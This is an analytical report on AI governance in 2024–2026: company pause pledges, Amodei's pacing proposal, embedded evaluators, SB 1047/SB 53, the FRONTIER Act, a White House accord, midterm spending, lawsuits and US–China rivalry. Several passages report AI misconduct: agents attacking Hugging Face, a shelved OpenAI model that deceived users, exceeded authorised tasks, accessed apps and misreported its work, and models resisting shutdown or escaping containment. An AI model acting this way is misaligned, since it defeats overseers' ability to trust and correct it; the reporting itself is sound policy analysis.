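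As competition grew, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved from a promise to stop towards a promise to stop if others did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop alone, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is what the payoff table would predict. Such a promise is weakest when competition is most intense, which is when people would most need it. Not every revision weakened a framework; in September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added the risk of models resisting shutdown to its own.

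### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was his fear that agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He stressed that training and technical progress would continue.

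His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing it whatever others did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He thought some of this would need government help to be legal.
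3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he described several levels of agreement for the third step. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He argued that countries would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles without ending deterrence.

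Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can teach researchers much more, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about the experiments, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to set up inspections and a legal way for companies to cooperate, both of which his plan needs and still lacks.

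*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman agreed next, and Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". The table shows the positions collected a few days later in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

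| | Coordinated slowdown | Own proposal or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | For | National safety rules, with companies cooperating even without government support |
| **Elon Musk, SpaceX** | For | Competitors get a week or two to test each other's new models |
| **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | For | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers |
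| **Satya Nadella, Microsoft** | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | A handful of companies must not control it |
| **Mark Zuckerberg, Meta** | Against | Each company makes its own models safe |
| **Jensen Huang, Nvidia** | Against | Market forces are enough, without new laws |

Zuckerberg argued that companies already face "significant liability" for harm, which gives them every reason to be careful. This argument holds for harms that end in a lawsuit, but nobody could sue after an extinction, and a far smaller disaster could bankrupt a company. Musk thought competitors would be better judges than officials because they understand the technology and want to keep each other honest. But competitors also have a reason to find fault with a rival's product, since they would like to delay it.

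Huang's company sells most of the chips that frontier companies use, so it would lose from a slowdown. In August he said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but within weeks he was putting the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). He wanted the industry to move "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026), though he added that this did not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Huang, like Zuckerberg, was happy for companies to slow down one at a time. In the payoff table, a company that slows down alone loses, so this approach is only likely to work if the table's payoffs are wrong.

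David Sacks, a former Trump official, drew a harsher conclusion from the same point. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. A refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, because a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to slow down on its own. But Sacks was right to ask for action, and the companies took a few steps over the next two months.

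### What did they give up?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at keeping to authorised tasks and reporting what it had done.

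Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was real restraint, since OpenAI had paid to train the model and expected it to be a major improvement. But customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. The cancellation didn't interrupt OpenAI's releases for long, either. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two further models, Sol and Luna, that same month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

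Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may be the larger sacrifice, though a company can postpone a listing without slowing its research.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's and would publish its findings. To count as independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company, among other conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and desks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR.

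The arrangement soon produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That fear is reasonable, though the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much Anthropic had removed.

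The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that embedded evaluators have a deeper weakness: bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank, but the evaluators have no such power behind them. In the payoff example, a penalty lowered the detection rate an agreement needs from 58% to 40%. Without an agreement to enforce, evaluators can tell the public that a company is racing but can't make it stop.

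On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety framework. A company meets the threshold if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current models. METR's estimate five days earlier suggests that part of the acceleration had already happened. Anthropic made the statement in a filing for its stock-market listing, where companies have legal reasons to describe risks accurately. The statement could also attract investors, because a company whose research is speeding up should soon have better products.

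Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not postpone its listing. It had filed draft papers in early June and then released Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubts that anyone in that position can be trusted to restrain the industry, even if their concern is genuine. Martin adds that the fall in AI shares gives companies a strong reason not to slow down.

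Amodei (2026) defended his strategy and proposed legislation in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

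The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) treats that admission as the main objection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one for better safety and one for superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the best safety practices are still inadequate would see this as a bad trade. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company behind the leader, and he says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving suggests that, by early November, the company had not yet slowed much.

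## How have legislatures, courts and voters responded?

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. A year later he signed one that mostly requires them to disclose their precautions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. The European Union has imposed stricter duties, while the US government has mostly relied on companies' promises.

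### Promises, an executive order and the EU's AI Act

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders take part in the testing and protect their model weights from theft, but they faced no penalties for breaking these promises. That October President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not forbid any model. Because it needed no vote in Congress, Biden could issue it quickly and Donald Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

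The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing. That approach hardly suited models that people can use for almost anything, so legislators added rules for these general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for letting companies regulate themselves. The Act became law in 2024. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

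Systemic risk is much broader than existential risk and covers serious harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. But the code of practice that explains the duties lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. European law therefore requires companies to assess a danger that Wiener described in 1960. However, each company that follows the code decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code.

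### SB 1047 and what survived of it

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

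The bill divided people along lines familiar from 2023, though not perfectly.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies and investors** | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| **Researchers** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng |
| **Others** | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress |

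Ng argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, just as it does not hold the maker of an electric motor responsible for what others build with it. Supporters could answer that a motor cannot copy itself or attack a computer network. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that the bill would hurt universities and small companies. None of them trained $100 million models, so the duties would not have applied to them directly, but many relied on models that Meta let anyone download. Meta might have stopped publishing these if it were held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener tried to address this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result.

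OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked Congress to require licences, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. The company's position was therefore formally consistent, but Congress was not close to passing any such rules. Three of the largest companies opposed the bill, which is also evidence against Ng's charge of regulatory capture.

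Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them. He dropped a proposed new agency and most of the state's power to sue companies before they had caused any harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies also supported the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. His point about size was a good one, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a capable model could cost far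 less to train than the models the bill covered. But it was an argument for a broader law, which Newsom did not propose. He asked experts, including Li, for advice. In their report, they recommended openness, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
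|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Required | Required, and companies must publish it |
| **Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe** | Required | – |
| **Ability to shut the model down** | Required | – |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | – |
| **Reporting of safety incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | Yes |
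| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The best argument for the law is that a company that breaks its own published plan now breaks the law, which was not true of the safety frameworks of 2023. The main limitation is that a company may rewrite its plan whenever it likes, provided it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, as it did in February 2026.

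New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law closely follows SB 53, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The AI industry soon spent heavily trying to keep Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, out of Congress.

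### Can Washington overrule the states?

Opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to get the federal government to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued in the New York Times that Congress should write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

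The White House then tried an executive order. A November 2025 draft, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed such laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Marc Andreessen and Ng had made the same argument in 2023. Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but failed, and their opponents included Republican governors. In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned.

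In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

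### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's rival draft

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. One of them, Scott Peters, was among the Democrats in Congress who had opposed SB 1047. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below extinction, so a legislator can vote for the bill without believing in existential risk, just as sceptics could sign the 2015 open letter.

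The duties grow with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. One that has spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Fines run up to $10 million a day for each violation, so a company that ignored a final order for the full 90 days could owe $900 million.

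The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't settle the dispute over p(doom), so the result depends heavily on the auditor's own estimate of the risk. An auditor who shared Paul Christiano's estimate could hardly pass any frontier model, whereas one who shared LeCun's could pass nearly all of them. Auditors do have a reason to be strict, since they lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to fall short, unless they had reported the problem and the developer ignored them.

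Another weakness of the bill is that officials may raise its thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, and if a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and also requires evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The drafts differ mainly in who checks the evaluators and who can stop a model.

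| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
| **Blocking a model** | The commerce secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court first |
| **Later standards** | Officials can set and update them | Only Congress can |
| **State laws on frontier AI safety** | Overridden | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

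Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. A court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Hashim also praises parts of the draft, including its rules for models that escape containment and for automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act handles less well.

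Anthropic had some reason to distrust officials. The Pentagon had declared it a threat to the supply chain, and the Center for AI Safety noted in June that the government had restricted the company's new model, Claude Fable, then lifted the restrictions within weeks. Officials who can suspend a model for safety could also use that power out of spite. But the FRONTIER Act already provides for a hearing, at which the government has to justify its order, followed by an appeal to the courts. A company that thinks its product could escape onto the internet within a year should prefer this process to one in which a lawsuit has to succeed before anyone can act.

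Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legislation. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

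Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further than either text and has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A ban would spare auditors from weighing benefits against the chance of extinction. But it would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. The usual stand-in for a definition, a limit on computing power, has the problem Newsom pointed out in 2024.

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September the full House had voted on none of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Amodei was still asking Congress for rules in December, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described his reception outside his own company as chilly.

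### The White House accord

Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown, chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump now uses for AI in general. The signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord asks for four layers of checks on frontier models:

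1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord goes further than the promises of 2023 by covering training as well as tests before release. But the last layer of oversight is the company's own directors. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

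Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, and each side interpreted it in line with its own views. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Huang and Zuckerberg, who both opposed a coordinated slowdown, could sign because the accord does not call for one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments. The White House also obtained voluntary commitments in 2023.

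### What did $79 million buy?

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna were among the largest donors. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

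*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Well over half went to primaries, including more than $20 million to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without getting an opponent of regulation nominated. The spending may still have shown other legislators that sponsoring such a bill can hurt their chances of election.

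After that, the networks grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections, and campaign finance experts suggested that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The largest sum in such a race was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

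The midterm results are weak evidence that voters favoured AI regulation, although Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter said they had favoured candidates who back regulation. Democrats did well everywhere, and in the closest races most Republicans supported by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Few voters had named AI among their most important issues, and Graham's opponent attacked her over data centres, not extinction.

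Win rates are no better as evidence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry's main group could claim to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races because it had spread money over candidates who were going to win anyway. About half of its $154.5 million still went to losers. The midterms do show that money could not protect the industry's chosen candidates from a hostile mood. Altman had already remarked in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The midterms also show that voters dislike data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can vote against a data centre because of noise rather than concern about existential risk.

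### Sued for slowing down and for carrying on

On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition on quality as well as price. If rivals agree to improve their chatbots more slowly, subscribers pay the same for a worse product.

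The subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to show one. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis went further by publicly endorsing a rival's proposal within hours, but they had settled no terms, and the companies kept releasing models. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which suggests he thought an agreement had yet to be made and might be unlawful. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for new laws, so the parts of his plan that depend on legislation are safer than those companies could carry out alone.

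Safety would be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangers the public. The court replied that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies that coordinated the pace of frontier AI development would get the same answer, which is a reason to take Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption seriously, whatever one thinks of his motives.

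The plaintiffs in the other lawsuit want nearly the opposite. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which let a judge order a company to stop a harmful practice even if no specific law forbids it. Their evidence includes the companies' own warnings. They argue that if a product's makers say it could end humanity, it is unfair to impose that risk on everybody else.

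The nonprofits also face obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, and the extinction they warn of has not happened. California's highest court relaxed the rule in 2023 by letting an organisation count staff time spent fighting a practice, which may be enough to let Public Citizen sue. A judge would then have to decide whether the danger is real, a question on which Hinton and LeCun disagree, and whether to halt an industry that the state's legislature chose to regulate through disclosure. Anthropic's draft bill would probably end a case like this one, because it would stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

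No court had ruled on either claim by early December. Both sets of plaintiffs are using company leaders' public statements about the danger, so a victory for either would give executives a reason to say less.

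## How did rivalry between countries shape the argument?

The day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Amodei's own essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Both men think advanced AI may decide which countries hold power, but they draw different conclusions. One is that countries should slow down together, because a careless race to build such powerful AI could kill everyone. The other is that a country should build it first, because if it slows down while its rival does not, it could end up at the rival's mercy.

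### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its Superalignment team. He pointed out that the computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of training methods had each roughly tripled every year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027, which would produce systems able to do AI research. He thought millions of copies of these systems could then make a decade's progress in a year or less, and that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

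Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with such a lead could stay in power permanently, so he wanted the United States to protect its companies' secrets from spies, build enormous data centres and eventually bring the work under government control. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. He thought that once its lead was clear, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

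The argument is serious, but it assumes that the country in front will use its lead to improve safety rather than to get further ahead, and that China will do little to stop a project meant to put it at America's mercy. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, having founded an investment firm that bets on AGI.

The main American tool for staying ahead, export controls on chips, was in place before ChatGPT. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. It cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as reasons, not the risk of extinction. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just within the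 limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those too.

Trump has used the controls less consistently. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than Biden had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies were ordering few.

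### What DeepSeek changed

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and coding, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, staff and the purchase of chips. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

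DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first version of the export controls, so the model was little evidence about the later, stricter version. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. People who opposed the controls still concluded that they had failed, or had even taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. R1 also undermined Aschenbrenner's plan, which relied on a comfortable lead. If the United States was only months ahead, it had less time to spend on safety, and politicians had a new reason to tell companies to hurry.

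### Racing and sabotage

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in "The Manhattan Trap" (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A rival that believes superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power has strong reason to attack before the project succeeds, so the race makes war more likely. The makers of a system powerful enough to defeat another great power might also fail to control it. Someone can reject this argument by denying that superintelligence would be so powerful, but that removes the reason for racing as well.

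In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" that the threat of attack could deter governments from trying to build superintelligence. A government would feel threatened by a rival's attempt whether or not the rival kept control of the system, and could respond first with spying, then with cyberattacks on the training run, and finally with missiles aimed at data centres. If every government expected this, none would make the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed. They also proposed tracking advanced chips to keep them from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States.

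Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The AI version requires a government to strike first, based on what its spies think a rival is about to build. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a spy agency recognises 90% of real bids for superintelligence and mistakes 5% of ordinary training runs for one. If there are 100 ordinary runs and one real bid, the agency can expect five false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

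Sabotage may also achieve little. A company can keep copies of its model in several places and start again, and a better training method might produce a leap in capability without any visible construction. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, which makes the threat hard to believe. Defenders can answer that even a small chance of attack might make leaders cautious, and that both sides could reduce false alarms by letting each other inspect their data centres. But governments willing to accept inspectors could use them to verify a slowdown without the missile threat. The strategy's best point, made against Aschenbrenner's, is that a rival will not simply watch.

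### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China both signed a joint statement on AI risk at Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration, signed by twenty-eight countries and the European Union, said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. It listed problems of control among the causes but did not mention extinction. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. China took part in the first day's talks but was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing models before release.

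At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could penalise one that broke its promise. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their safety institutes in a network.

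The French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action". About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, criticised European regulation, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little on national security.

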